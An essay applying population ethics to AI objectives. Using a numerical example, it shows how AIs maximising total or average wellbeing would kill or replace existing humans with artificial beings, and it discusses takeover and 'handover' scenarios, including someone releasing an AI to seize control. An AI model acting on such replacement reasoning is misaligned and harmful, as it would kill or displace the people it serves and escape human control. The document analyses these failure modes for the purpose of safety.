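# Person-affecting and impersonal wellbeing objectives for AI, and whether they protect existing humans

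## What does it mean to count wellbeing for particular people or for the world?

Impersonal and person-affecting objectives are two kinds of goal that developers could give an AI system meant to promote wellbeing. On an impersonal objective, wellbeing counts no matter who has it. On a person-affecting objective, the weight of a person's wellbeing depends on whether that person exists now, or will exist whatever the AI chooses. The distinction comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people live, who they are and how well their lives go. In *Population axiology*, Greaves surveys the main theories and finds that they all face objections that look serious. Impossibility theorems explain why. They show that no theory can satisfy every principle in certain sets, even though each principle seems compelling. Developers therefore cannot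 take a settled answer from the philosophical literature.

Suppose people give a very capable AI a single instruction, to maximise human wellbeing. The instruction leaves open whose wellbeing counts. This matters little as long as the AI's choices do not change who exists. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) reports that utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on wellbeing, agree that when the number of people is constant, the thing to promote is the sum of their wellbeing. But an AI that managed land, energy and medicine for a century would affect how many children people have, and perhaps whether beings of some other kind come into existence. It would have to decide whether a good life it could create counts alongside the lives of people who already exist.

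### Wellbeing, totals and averages

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Population ethicists usually represent the wellbeing in a whole life as a number. The number is positive if the life is worth living, negative if it is bad for the person living it, and zero if it is neutral. A neutral life may contain nothing good or bad, or equal amounts of both. Chappell and colleagues warn that the units are a simplification and that nobody can measure wellbeing so precisely in practice.

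On the total view, the value of an outcome is its total wellbeing, N × Q, where N is the number of people and Q is their average wellbeing. On the average view, it is Q alone. A world of 100 people at wellbeing level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both contain 1,000 units of wellbeing, so they are equally good on the total view. The smaller world is better on the average view because its average is 10 rather than 5. The two views can disagree only when the number of people differs.

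The total view counts added wellbeing the same whether it comes from improving an existing life or creating a new one. Chappell and colleagues point out that, on this view, it is better, other things being equal, to create a new person at wellbeing level 100 than to raise an existing person from level 1 to level 100, because the new life adds 100 units and the improvement adds only 99.

Average wellbeing depends on who is counted. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) averages over the whole lives of everyone who ever lives. Some writers had counted only the people alive after an act, which implies that killing everyone except the most ecstatic would be an improvement, because the average among the survivors would rise. Parfit calls this absurd. To avoid it, a designer who wanted an AI to maximise average wellbeing would have to make sure the AI kept counting people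 after they died.

Both views are impersonal, and neither refers to humans. If an artificial being can have wellbeing, its wellbeing counts as much as anyone's. A designer could exclude artificial beings by keeping the word "human" in the instruction. But new humans would still count, and the AI could still gain by replacing less happy people with happier ones.

### Making people happy and making happy people

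In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) responds to the common objection that utilitarianism obliges everyone to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. Part of the reply is a story about averages, in which the king of an imaginary country, Fervia, tells the Fervians that their general happiness will soon increase greatly because a city of extremely happy Martians is about to join the country. The average will rise only because the king is counting the Martians as "Fervians", and none of the existing Fervians will be any happier.

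A happy child moves the average in the same way. If N people have an average happiness of 1 and a couple has a child at level 2, the new average is (N + 2)/(N + 1), which is above 1 even though none of the original N people has gained anything. Narveson thinks it makes no sense to say that the child has gained either, because "happier" compares two states of one person, and the child was not in any state before existing.

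On this reading, the utilitarian duty is that if a person exists, they should be as happy as possible. Nobody breaks this duty by not creating a happy person. But parents can break the duty to prevent suffering by having a child they know will be miserable, because that child actually suffers and they could have prevented it. Philosophers call this result the procreation asymmetry, in which there is a reason not to create a bad life but at most a weak reason to create a good one.

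In *Moral problems of population*, Narveson (1973) stated the position in a sentence that later writers often quote: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005) calls the underlying idea "the intuition of neutrality" and believes it is our most common intuition on the subject. Narveson has since softened his position. In *Population and Having Children Now*, written after he abandoned utilitarianism, he grants that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, but he still denies that parents benefit someone by bringing that person into existence.

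Parfit turned the dispute into one about the form of a moral principle. *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, an early reply to Narveson, contrasts an impersonal principle, "We ought to increase happiness", with a person-affecting one, "It is better to do what affects people for the better". *Reasons and Persons* states the person-affecting idea more generally. According to its Person-affecting Restriction, we should explain the part of morality concerned with wellbeing entirely in terms of what is good or bad for the people our acts affect.

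Parfit found a problem with that wording. If causing someone to exist can benefit that person, which Narveson denies, then every new happy being is a beneficiary, the benefits add up, and the outcome that benefits people most is the one with the largest total wellbeing. A principle that is person-affecting in form then has the same implications as the total view. A developer who told an AI to do whatever benefits people most, thinking this kept it focused on the people already here, could end up with an AI that maximises total wellbeing.

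Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives a more recent definition, which excludes the total view. It defines a view as person-affecting if the moral weight of a person's welfare depends on that person's "temporal or modal status", meaning when the person exists, or whether the person exists only if someone makes a certain choice. People whose wellbeing such a view discounts are called "extra", and the total view treats nobody as extra. Person-affecting views differ over who is extra and how heavily to discount them. Many of them face the non-identity problem, which arises because large choices change which particular people later exist.

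### What "protecting humanity" can mean

Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, begins by imagining that people discover how to live for a thousand years, by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died. Nobody has killed them, and no other species has displaced them. Parfit still thinks it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what later generations could achieve.

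The phrase "protecting humanity" covers at least three demands: that the AI does not kill living people, that other beings do not displace humans, and that humans go on having children. In the thousand-year case, one of these demands is not met, while the others are.

An AI could satisfy some of these and not others. It could kill everyone now alive and raise a happier generation from stored embryos, so a rule that keeps the human species going need not protect anyone living today. It could let people live long, comfortable lives while artificial beings, rather than human children, took over the world after them, which a rule against killing would not by itself prevent. It could also let a few humans go on having children in a small reserve and give nearly everything else to artificial beings. Human births would continue, but this would still look to most people like displacement.

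### Ten people and four outcomes

A small numerical example helps to compare objectives. Ten people are alive, and an AI controls all the resources they depend on. It can bring about one of four outcomes. The figures show wellbeing per individual, counted from now on.

| Outcome | The ten living people | New human children | New artificial beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 40 each | 10, at 80 each | none |
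| Killing and replacement | 0 each | none | 100, at 100 each |
| Succession without killing | 45 each | none | 90, at 100 each |
| Last generation | 55 each | none | none |

In Renewal, the AI supports the ten, and they have ten children. In Killing and replacement, it kills the ten immediately and painlessly and uses the resources for 100 artificial beings. In Succession without killing, the ten live out their lives slightly better off than in Renewal, but they have no children, and 90 artificial beings follow them. In Last generation, the AI uses all the resources for the ten, and nobody comes after them.

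Only Renewal meets all three demands. In Last generation there is no killing or displacement, but human births stop. Succession without killing spares the living people but fails the other two demands, and Killing and replacement fails all three.

The example assumes that artificial beings can have wellbeing and that an impersonal objective includes it. It counts only wellbeing from now on, so the 40 in Renewal is the ten's remaining wellbeing, while the children's 80 covers their entire lives. Similarly, the 0 in Killing and replacement means that the AI leaves the ten no further wellbeing, not that their lives were neutral.

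The AI cannot change past wellbeing, so it is the same in all four outcomes. Including it would add the same amount to every total and leave their ranking unchanged. It could change the ranking of averages, because the same amount would be divided among ten individuals in Last generation and 110 in Killing and replacement. Parfit's version of the average view would include past wellbeing because it covers whole lives. The example counts only wellbeing that the AI can still affect, and it includes the ten in the average even when the AI kills them.

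The figures for the ten also include how other people's existence or absence affects them. Narveson separates the direct effect of creating a person, which is that person's own happiness, from the indirect effects on everyone else. The pleasure parents take in their children is an indirect effect already included in the 40 in Renewal, and any sadness at being the last humans is already included in the 55 in Last generation. Someone who thinks most people would be wretched without successors will find 55 too high, but the example assumes that the additional resources more than make up for the loss.

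The AI has to choose because its stock of land, energy and materials is fixed, and whatever supports one life is unavailable for another. With an unlimited supply, it could keep the ten at 55, help them to have children and create artificial beings as well. In the example, the ten are best off when nobody follows them. Each of them loses 10 units if the AI makes room for 90 artificial beings, and 15 if they raise ten human children. The resources that keep the ten alive at 45 each in Succession without killing would otherwise support ten more artificial beings at 100 each.

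That loss depends on the artificial beings turning resources into wellbeing more efficiently than humans do. The example stipulates this, but it is a reasonable assumption about an AI that can design the beings it creates, since an AI maximising the total would have reason to design them for efficiency. Parfit quotes a passage from Mackay's book *The Technology of Happiness* that takes the same attitude to people. Mackay compares sentient beings to boilers. He says that just as an engineer selects the boilers that make the best use of coal, justice will select the beings with "the maximum efficiency at converting resources into happiness". Parfit remarks that one could call this a grotesque distortion of morality, and presents the Person-affecting Restriction as a way of rejecting it. The boiler comparison is a fairly accurate description of what an AI would compute if it had a fixed stock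 of resources and valued every unit of wellbeing alike.

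## Would an AI maximising total or average wellbeing replace humanity?

Given the figures in the example, an AI that maximised total wellbeing would kill the ten people and use their resources for artificial beings. An AI that maximised average wellbeing would also prefer artificial successors to human children, but whether it killed anyone would depend on how it counted the dead.

| Outcome | Total | Average, counting anyone the AI kills at zero | Average, leaving out anyone the AI kills |
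|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 1,200 | 60 | 60 |
| Killing and replacement | 10,000 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Succession without killing | 9,450 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Last generation | 550 | 55 | 55 |

Killing and replacement has more than eight times the total of Renewal, but most of that gain does not require killing. Succession without killing already reaches 9,450. Killing adds another 550, because the resources that give the ten people 450 units between them would give ten more artificial beings 1,000. A total maximiser therefore has a very strong reason to prefer artificial successors to human ones, and a much weaker reason to kill the people already there, since killing them adds only about 6% to the total. It still kills them, because it chooses the option with the highest total even when the difference is small.

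The result for average wellbeing depends on whether the AI counts the people it kills. If it leaves them out, Killing and replacement scores a perfect 100, because everyone who remains is at 100. Parfit called this result absurd. If the AI keeps counting the ten, with no further wellbeing, the score falls to 90.9 and Succession without killing scores highest. In a real system, this could depend on whether a program divides by the number of individuals alive at the end or by the number alive at any time since it started. A programmer might easily choose one without noticing that the choice affects whether the AI favours killing.

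Counting the dead in the average protects the ten only if the artificial beings do not use resources too efficiently. If the resources that keep the ten alive could support 82 more of these beings rather than ten more, Killing and replacement would contain 172 beings at 100. Its average would then be just over 94.5 even with the dead included, so the AI would kill the ten.

Parfit's version of the average, which covers whole lives, can produce yet another result. Suppose each of the ten had already enjoyed 50 units before the AI started. Last generation would then average 105 and Succession without killing would average 99.5, so the AI would devote everything to the ten and let humanity end with them. Renewal, the only outcome in which living people survive and humans go on having children, does not rank first under any of these measures.

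### Replacing humans one at a time

The philosopher Frank Hong has a more general argument that depends less on the figures. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten artificial beings, each with 100 times the human's wellbeing. Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement holds that replacing a happy human in any population with ten such beings, while leaving everyone else as they were, makes the population better.

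If 100 humans use all the resources in the universe, then replacing one of them with ten artificial beings improves the world, according to the principle. Each further replacement improves it again, until there are 1,000 artificial beings and no humans. If every replacement is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the world without humans is better than the original and every mixture in between. Some philosophers question transitivity, but it holds for any AI that ranks outcomes by giving each a single score, because numbers are ordered transitively. Such an AI avoids the conclusion only if it scores at least one of the new populations no higher than the one before it.

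On most of the familiar views, every swap is an improvement. If each human's wellbeing is 1, a swap removes 1 unit from the total and adds 1,000. The first swap raises the average from 1 to about 10, and the last brings it to 100. With numbers this lopsided, the average rises at every step even if the AI kills the humans and still includes them in the average with a wellbeing of zero.

Prioritarianism gives more weight to gains for those who are worse off, which here would be humans, but it can still favour replacing them. The view is commonly written by taking the square root of each individual's wellbeing before adding. A human at 1 then contributes 1, and ten artificial beings at 100 contribute 10 each, so the replacement still raises the total from 1 to 100. Even if a designer gave no value to wellbeing above the best human level, ten beings at that level would contribute ten times as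 much as one human at the same level. Neither adjustment reduces the large part of the gain that comes from having more beings.

On critical-level views, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds a threshold set above zero. If the threshold is c, each life contributes its wellbeing minus c. Replacing a human at wellbeing 1 with ten beings at 100 is then an improvement whenever 10 × (100 − c) is greater than 1 − c, which is true for every c below 111. A threshold above 111 would rule out the replacement, but every human life would then fall far below it and count as making the world worse, so an AI with that objective would have reason to prefer an empty world.

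Hong's proposed solution gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. Strong person-affecting views also reject the first swap, because it makes nobody better off.

Beneficent Replacement compares populations but does not specify why the human is missing. The AI might kill someone, or wait for them to die and create artificial beings in place of a child. On the total view, this difference matters only insofar as it affects wellbeing.

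### Why artificial beings might be so efficient

The ratio of a thousand to one is an assumption, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons to expect large ratios. They start from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Nozick introduced it in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make such a being possible in practice. They consider "monster" pejorative and propose "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing.

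Their most secure reason is that software can be copied almost instantly once the hardware exists. A digital population could therefore grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries, stopping only when it ran short of machines or energy. Parfit had already noticed that we can imagine millions of lives, even though it is hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human life.

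Digital minds would probably also be cheap to maintain, because they would not need housing, transport or medicine, and virtual versions of most goods cost less than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could support one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Computer chips run millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think we should count the experienced years.

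Engineered minds could also have better experiences than humans. Human pleasure evolved to serve reproduction, so our enjoyment of food is limited by our hunger, and repeated pleasures become boring. A designer could leave out these limits. More speculatively, a designer could make pleasures more intense than any a human brain can have. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal adds nearly as much to its reproductive prospects, so selection favoured making the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineered minds could be built without that imbalance.

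Some theories identify wellbeing with getting what one wants. On the simplest of these, super-beneficiaries are almost trivial to build, because a designer can give them wants that are already satisfied, such as Shulman and Bostrom's example of a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. A developer might choose preference satisfaction as a measure because attributing preferences to a machine does not require settling whether it is conscious. But this is also the measure on which humans are easiest to outcompete.

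On other theories, much depends on whether artificial beings can have wellbeing at all, but an AI could act without being sure that they can. Suppose it assigns probability r to the artificial beings in the example having wellbeing at 100, and otherwise counts them at zero. The expected total is 10,000 × r for Killing and replacement, 450 + 9,000 × r for Succession without killing, and 1,200 for Renewal. Succession without killing overtakes Renewal once r passes one in twelve, and Killing and replacement has the highest total once r passes 45%. With Hong's ratio, a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand would be enough to justify replacing a human. A total maximiser would therefore need very strong doubts about machine consciousness to prefer human children.

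The artificial beings would not be safe either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the owner of a digital mind could erase it and immediately run a copy of the newest edition on the same hardware. A total maximiser would replace its own creations like this whenever a better design became available.

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend replacing humanity. They warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, and that respecting those interests naively could be disastrous for humans.

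### From replacement to killing

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has worked on AI and ethics, objects to the total view because it allows an AI to replace people. If an AI painlessly kills one person and creates another who is just as happy, total wellbeing is unchanged, so the act is neutral. If it can kill a billion people and create a billion and one equally happy people, the total view obliges it to do so. The survivors' grief counts against killing, but an AI can avoid causing it by killing whole families and communities together. By that reasoning, it would do best to kill all humans at once and replace them with a slightly larger population.

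Armstrong also denies that rational decision-making pushes anyone towards the total view. There are good arguments that a consistent agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, but those arguments don't limit which outcomes get high numbers. Adding up wellbeing also requires a common scale. Multiplying all of one individual's utilities by a thousand leaves that individual's preferences unchanged but changes the sum, so somebody has to choose how to scale each individual's utilities relative to everyone else's. In the example, somebody chose the scale that gives an artificial being 100 and a human 45. If the artificial beings were given 8 each instead, Renewal would have the highest total.

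Philosophers raised the objection well before anyone applied it to AI. In 1984, Dale Jamieson wrote that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people replace them. Knutsson (2019) quotes him in *The world destruction argument*, which is mainly about negative utilitarianism, the view that only the reduction of suffering matters. Critics have said since the 1950s that negative utilitarians ought to destroy the world if they could. Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarians, who often make this criticism, have a similar problem, and gives two cases to show it.

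In the case called Suboptimal Earth, an agent can kill all humans, or every sentient creature on the planet, and replace them with new beings, such as genetically engineered creatures, brains in vats or conscious machines. The future would then contain more wellbeing, though perhaps only slightly more. In Suboptimal Paradise, the world is already a paradise without any suffering, but someone can still raise total wellbeing a little by killing everyone and replacing them with other beings. Ordinary utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right in both cases. The paradise case shows that the argument does not depend on human lives going badly, so an AI could have a reason to replace people even after making them extremely happy.

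Knutsson also considers how an AI with roughly utilitarian values might kill everyone. It might concentrate on the rest of the universe and use up what people need to live, turn their bodies into something that produces wellbeing more effectively, or kill them to stop them from interfering.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar outcome from a different instruction. Bostrom considers a proposal to tell a superintelligent AI to do whatever is morally right and let it work out what that is. If the right thing turned out to be maximising pleasure, the AI might convert all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Running existing human minds is very unlikely to be the most efficient use of that matter, so everyone would probably die. The AI would have adopted a total objective by working out what is right, without anyone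 programming it in. Bostrom adds that people would lose more than an ordinary lifespan, since a friendly superintelligence could have given them much longer and richer lives.

### Practical reasons against killing

Utilitarians usually answer cases like Knutsson's by saying that mass killing would not produce the best results in practice, because plots fail, victims fight back, and people willing to compromise tend to get more of what they want. Knutsson accepts that these considerations have force and thinks a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI would plausibly be best from a utilitarian point of view.

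In the example, if an attempt to kill the ten had more than a 5.5% chance of ending with no wellbeing for anyone, Succession without killing would have the higher expected total, and the AI would leave them alive. But a more capable AI would make fewer mistakes and be less threatened by resistance. The practical reasons for sparing people are therefore a poor safeguard, because they are strongest when the AI is weak and people could stop it anyway. They also do little for human children, because succession would still beat renewal by a wide margin.

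Another common answer is that people should not calculate totals, because they do it badly and favour themselves. They will do more good by holding firmly to rules such as the one against killing. Knutsson has two main objections. One is that the theory still classes the killing as right whenever it would have the best results, whatever rules people follow. The other is that the best rules differ from one agent to another, so it might be best for some president or dictator to be prepared to kill when enough wellbeing is at stake. This exception would seem to apply even better to a superintelligent AI than to a dictator, since the case for following rules rests largely on the errors humans make.

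Shulman replied to Knutsson's cases in an online discussion, where he said he is not a utilitarian. He is more sympathetic than most people to judging acts by their consequences, but here he gives more weight to contractarian reasons, which concern the terms on which people with different values could agree to live together. He thinks taking everything from the existing population would be absurdly single-minded, given how little of the universe they need. He also argues that convinced utilitarians should want to commit in advance never to do this, because other people will cooperate with them if they make that commitment and fight them if they don't.

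Knutsson replied with the case of a totalitarian leader who can ignore everyone else's wishes and has never made any such commitment. Shulman thought that even this leader would have some practical reasons to hold back. The leader might be living in a simulation set up to see how rulers behave, or might one day meet other civilisations. But Shulman granted that one could assume these reasons away, and that a purely utilitarian leader would then commit atrocities. He saw this as a reason for everyone else to keep such a person from getting power.

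This is fairly good advice for AI developers, although, as another participant pointed out, it is not a defence of utilitarianism. A total maximiser that had gained control of the world would be in the position of Knutsson's leader, and nobody could count on it to make a binding commitment at that stage. Its developers would have to build that commitment into its objective beforehand, or keep it from gaining power.

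Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. One argument is that if only experience matters and personal identity does not, the end of one stream of experience is no loss when a better one begins. Those who argue this way also distrust the intuition against replacement, because they think evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was correct. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in Knutsson's translation, pictures a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot" and hopes that such beings will take our place. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö doesn't mention killing humans and may have a gradual, peaceful replacement in mind. Succession without killing would achieve most of a total maximiser's objective.

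### The charge against AI companies

In September 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, turned this concern into an accusation against particular companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published in AI Frontiers, he argues that a large fraction of the people developing AI hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, and that this endangers humanity. If AIs can have wellbeing, he writes, the theory requires us to count it impartially, and if they can have far more of it than humans can, the theory favours giving them everything.

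This is largely correct about what the total view implies, subject to the practical reasons above. The evidence about what people at the companies believe is weaker. Hendrycks relies on estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch, based on his own impressions, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists personal ties, including a shared house and two marriages, between senior people at Anthropic and founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These ties are weak evidence of what anyone thinks about replacing humanity.

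The quotations are more direct, but the utilitarian ones come mostly from outside the companies. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian writer, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, although AI Frontiers acknowledges that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. Both have worked at Forethought, a think tank. Hendrycks also cites a distinction, once used at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford, between "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, and "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If AIs replaced humanity without killing anyone, that would be a disaster in terms of hx-risk but would barely count as an x-risk.

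Hendrycks concedes that perhaps nobody the essay names would endorse human extinction. The worry is that someone might risk it. Suppose voters decided to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Someone who thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future AI wellbeing might release an AI capable of taking over, accepting some risk that humans would die out. Anyone who maximised expected total wellbeing and believed figures like those in the example would take that gamble. Hendrycks does not establish that the people running AI companies would reason this way, and many people who find utilitarianism attractive reject its extreme conclusions.

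Effective altruists replied to the essay in the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One pointed out that the movement worries almost obsessively about human extinction, and listed reasons why a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control, such as doubt that AIs can have wellbeing, or fear that theirs would be negative. Doubt alone would have to be strong to justify human control, as the one-in-twelve threshold suggests, but a serious chance of vast suffering could be enough. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, when slave owners would once have found impartiality just as unwelcome. Someone else observed that even a person who wanted happy AIs to inherit the world would first have to align them, because an AI with arbitrary goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing.

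Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since rejected a related charge, though not in direct reply to Hendrycks. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Amodei denied around the end of November that he or Anthropic supports "handover", the idea that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's future. Williams thinks the denial is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own writing and with more explicit statements by other leaders at the company, and cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Even if that estimate is right, people can support handover without supporting the replacement of humanity, because an AI in control could keep people alive and help them to have children, or do neither, depending on its objective.

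### Counting only human wellbeing

A developer who wanted to keep an impersonal objective could try to avoid these outcomes by telling the AI to count only human wellbeing. This works in the example. The total is then 0 for Killing and replacement, 450 for Succession without killing, 550 for Last generation and 1,200 for Renewal. Renewal also has the highest average, at 60, so the AI would keep the ten humans alive and help them to have children.

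It would do so only because the example offers no better way of producing human wellbeing. In a fifth possible outcome, the AI kills the ten and uses everything to raise 20 genetically engineered humans from stored embryos. They need less food and space than ordinary people, rarely feel low, and each have a lifetime wellbeing of 100. The total is 2,000, compared with 1,200 for Renewal. The average is 100 if the AI leaves out the dead, and still 67 if it counts them. If this outcome were available, both kinds of maximiser would kill the ten, and every being they created would be human.

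Shulman and Bostrom expect that technology could also greatly improve the balance of pleasure and pain for biological humans, though less easily than for digital minds. Changing an existing brain might require surgery or elaborate drugs, and a radical change might destroy the person's identity. For an AI with an impersonal objective, these are reasons to replace existing people with new ones, because a human designed to be happier from the beginning would not need surgery and would have no earlier identity to lose.

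The restriction also leaves open what counts as human. The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that many people who reject succession by AI still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species, provided they are transformed versions of ourselves. Some of these people hope to upload their minds to computers. If an uploaded mind counts as human, the restriction excludes very little, because an AI could upload one contented person and run as many copies as its hardware allowed. Shulman and Bostrom note that it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, so the developer would have to decide that too.

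Limiting the definition to unmodified biological humans would rule out the uploads and the engineered embryos. It would still allow the AI to select ordinary embryos for a cheerful temperament and good health, and to kill living people when the resources they used could support happier ones.

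## Does counting only the people alive now stop an AI from killing them?

An AI with a fixed-list objective, which counts only the people alive when it starts, would not kill all ten people in the example. Their total wellbeing would be 0 under Killing and replacement, 400 under Renewal, 450 under Succession without killing and 550 under Last generation, so killing everyone is the worst option. Making the artificial replacements happier does not change this, because the objective does not count their wellbeing.

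This protection holds only if the AI treats a painless death as a loss. It also protects the ten only as a group, so the AI may still have a reason to kill one of them to benefit the others.

### Why death has to count as a loss

The ten feel no pain in Killing and replacement, but they score badly because they miss the life they would otherwise have had. This is the usual explanation of why death is bad, and *Death's Distinctive Harm* reports a consensus around it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), a woman called Hilda dies painlessly at 25. If she had lived, she would have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones. Her life as a whole would have gone better, so dying is bad for her. If the 25 years would have been bad, dying could have been good for her.

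An AI with a fixed list would reason the same way. It would keep Hilda alive if it expected the rest of her life to be good on balance, and kill her if it expected the rest to be bad and had no way to improve it. Whether she wanted to live would matter only through its effect on her wellbeing.

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death harms nobody. He thought that only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful ones are bad. He seems to have assumed that anything else can be bad for a person only by causing bad experiences. Being dead is not an experience, and it doesn't cause any, because the dead no longer exist to have them.

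The usual reply, from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that things can also be good or bad for us because of what they prevent. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain, and being unconscious during a joyful occasion is bad for someone who would have enjoyed it.

For an AI, the dangerous part of Epicurus's argument is the assumption that missing out on something is not bad. The claim about pleasure poses little danger by itself, because an AI that maximised the future pleasure of the ten would still count killing them as the loss of all that pleasure. But suppose a developer told the AI not to harm anyone on the list, and defined harm as a painful experience. Painful dental treatment would then count as harm, but killing people in their sleep would not. If the AI also gave any weight to the wellbeing of artificial beings, it would kill the ten.

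The same assumption affects what is bad about human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, defends an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only to the extent that it causes suffering or cuts lives short. Narveson's position is another example of this view. If an AI killed everyone painlessly, people with this view would object to the billions of premature deaths, but not to the end of the species itself. If they also agreed with Epicurus that death is not bad for the person who dies, they would not object to the deaths either.

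Even if a developer accepts that death is a loss, an AI's objective can fail to protect existing people if it measures their wellbeing only at the present moment. The encyclopedia distinguishes how well a person's whole life goes from how well off the person is at a particular moment. Having a cavity filled makes a patient worse off during the drilling but better off over a lifetime. An AI that maximised the current total wellbeing of the people on its list would have a reason to kill the patient during the drilling, because the patient's wellbeing would be negative at that moment and death would remove it from the total.

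If the AI instead maximised average wellbeing among the survivors, it would face the result that Parfit called absurd, in which killing people with below-average wellbeing raises the average. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about an AI that maximises average utility at each moment. They think it would prefer a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". Counting only a fixed list of people would stop the AI from raising the average by adding happier beings, but not by killing less happy ones.

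One solution is to count a person's wellbeing as 0 at every moment after death and add up their wellbeing over all moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a dead person does not actually have a wellbeing of 0, because a corpse cannot be well or badly off. Entering 0 still gives the AI the right answer, because death then lowers the total by exactly the amount of good life the person loses.

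### Five kinds of person-affecting view

A fixed list is only one way to prioritize particular people. Thornley sorts person-affecting views into five families, according to whose wellbeing they discount.

| Family | Who is extra |
|---|---|
| Presentism | People who do not exist yet |
| Actualism | People who do not exist and never will |
| Necessitarianism | People whose existence depends on the choice |
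| Comparativism | When comparing two outcomes, people who exist in only one of them |
| Harm minimisation | People in an outcome where they exist, compared with one where they do not |

On harm-minimisation views, a person's harm is how far their wellbeing falls short of what it could have been, and nobody is harmed in an outcome where they never exist.

The ten are not extra on any of these views, because they exist now and nothing the AI does can change the fact that they have existed. The views disagree about how much the good lives of extra people can justify, and Thornley describes three levels of strictness. Suppose Nicholas has a wellbeing of 100, and someone could create Vivianne, who would have a good life. If creating her makes nobody worse off, it is permissible but not required on all three levels.

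- On very hard views, it is wrong to create Vivianne if this makes Nicholas worse off at all, or if it also means creating a third person, Mana, who has a bad life.
- On hard views, creating both Vivianne and Mana is permissible if Vivianne's life is good enough, but making Nicholas worse off is not.
- On soft views, either cost is acceptable if Vivianne's life is good enough.

Hard and very hard views generally rule out Killing and replacement, because each of the ten would be at least 40 units better off in any other outcome. It also causes the most total harm. Each of the ten could have had 55 units, so the total harm is 550 in Killing and replacement, 150 in Renewal, 100 in Succession without killing and 0 in Last generation. The artificial beings are not harmed by never existing.

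A soft view might permit the killing. In Thornley's example, Nicholas loses only one unit of wellbeing, and someone could accept that loss while refusing to sacrifice ten lives. But the definition of a soft view doesn't limit how large the loss can be. Soft views never require the sacrifice, which is somewhat reassuring when a person is deciding, because most people would choose not to kill. An AI would need another rule for choosing among the permissible options. If that rule favoured the largest total wellbeing, the AI would kill the ten people.

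A further problem with strong actualism, a version of actualism, is that the best outcome can depend on which one the AI chooses. If the AI creates the artificial beings, they are no longer extra but actual individuals whose wellbeing counts in full. Thornley points out that this can mean someone had a duty to create a happy person if they did so, and a duty not to if they didn't. In the example, if the AI kills the ten and creates the artificial beings, all 110 are actual, and Killing and replacement is the best outcome for them, with a total of 10,000. If it chooses Last generation, only the ten are actual, and Last generation is best for them. Renewal and Succession without killing also come out best if the AI chooses them. Thornley adds that such a duty does not have its usual force while someone is still deciding, but an AI that expected itself to kill could use this reasoning to justify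 killing.

Comparativism has a smaller gap. If the 90 artificial beings in Succession without killing would also exist in Killing and replacement, they are not extra when the AI compares those two outcomes. If killing the ten raised each of the 90 from 100 to 106, the 90 would gain 540 and the ten would lose 450, so Killing and replacement would be the better of the two. It would still be worse than Renewal or Last generation, where none of the 90 exist.

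The views also differ over bad lives. Thornley imagines that Nikita makes existing people slightly worse off to prevent the creation of a huge number of people with awful lives. Symmetric views, which ignore the wellbeing of extra people whether it is good or bad, imply that this is wrong. Likewise, an AI that counts only a fixed list of people would not give up anything to stop its artificial beings from suffering. Many philosophers therefore prefer asymmetric views, which count bad lives in full even when the people living them are extra.

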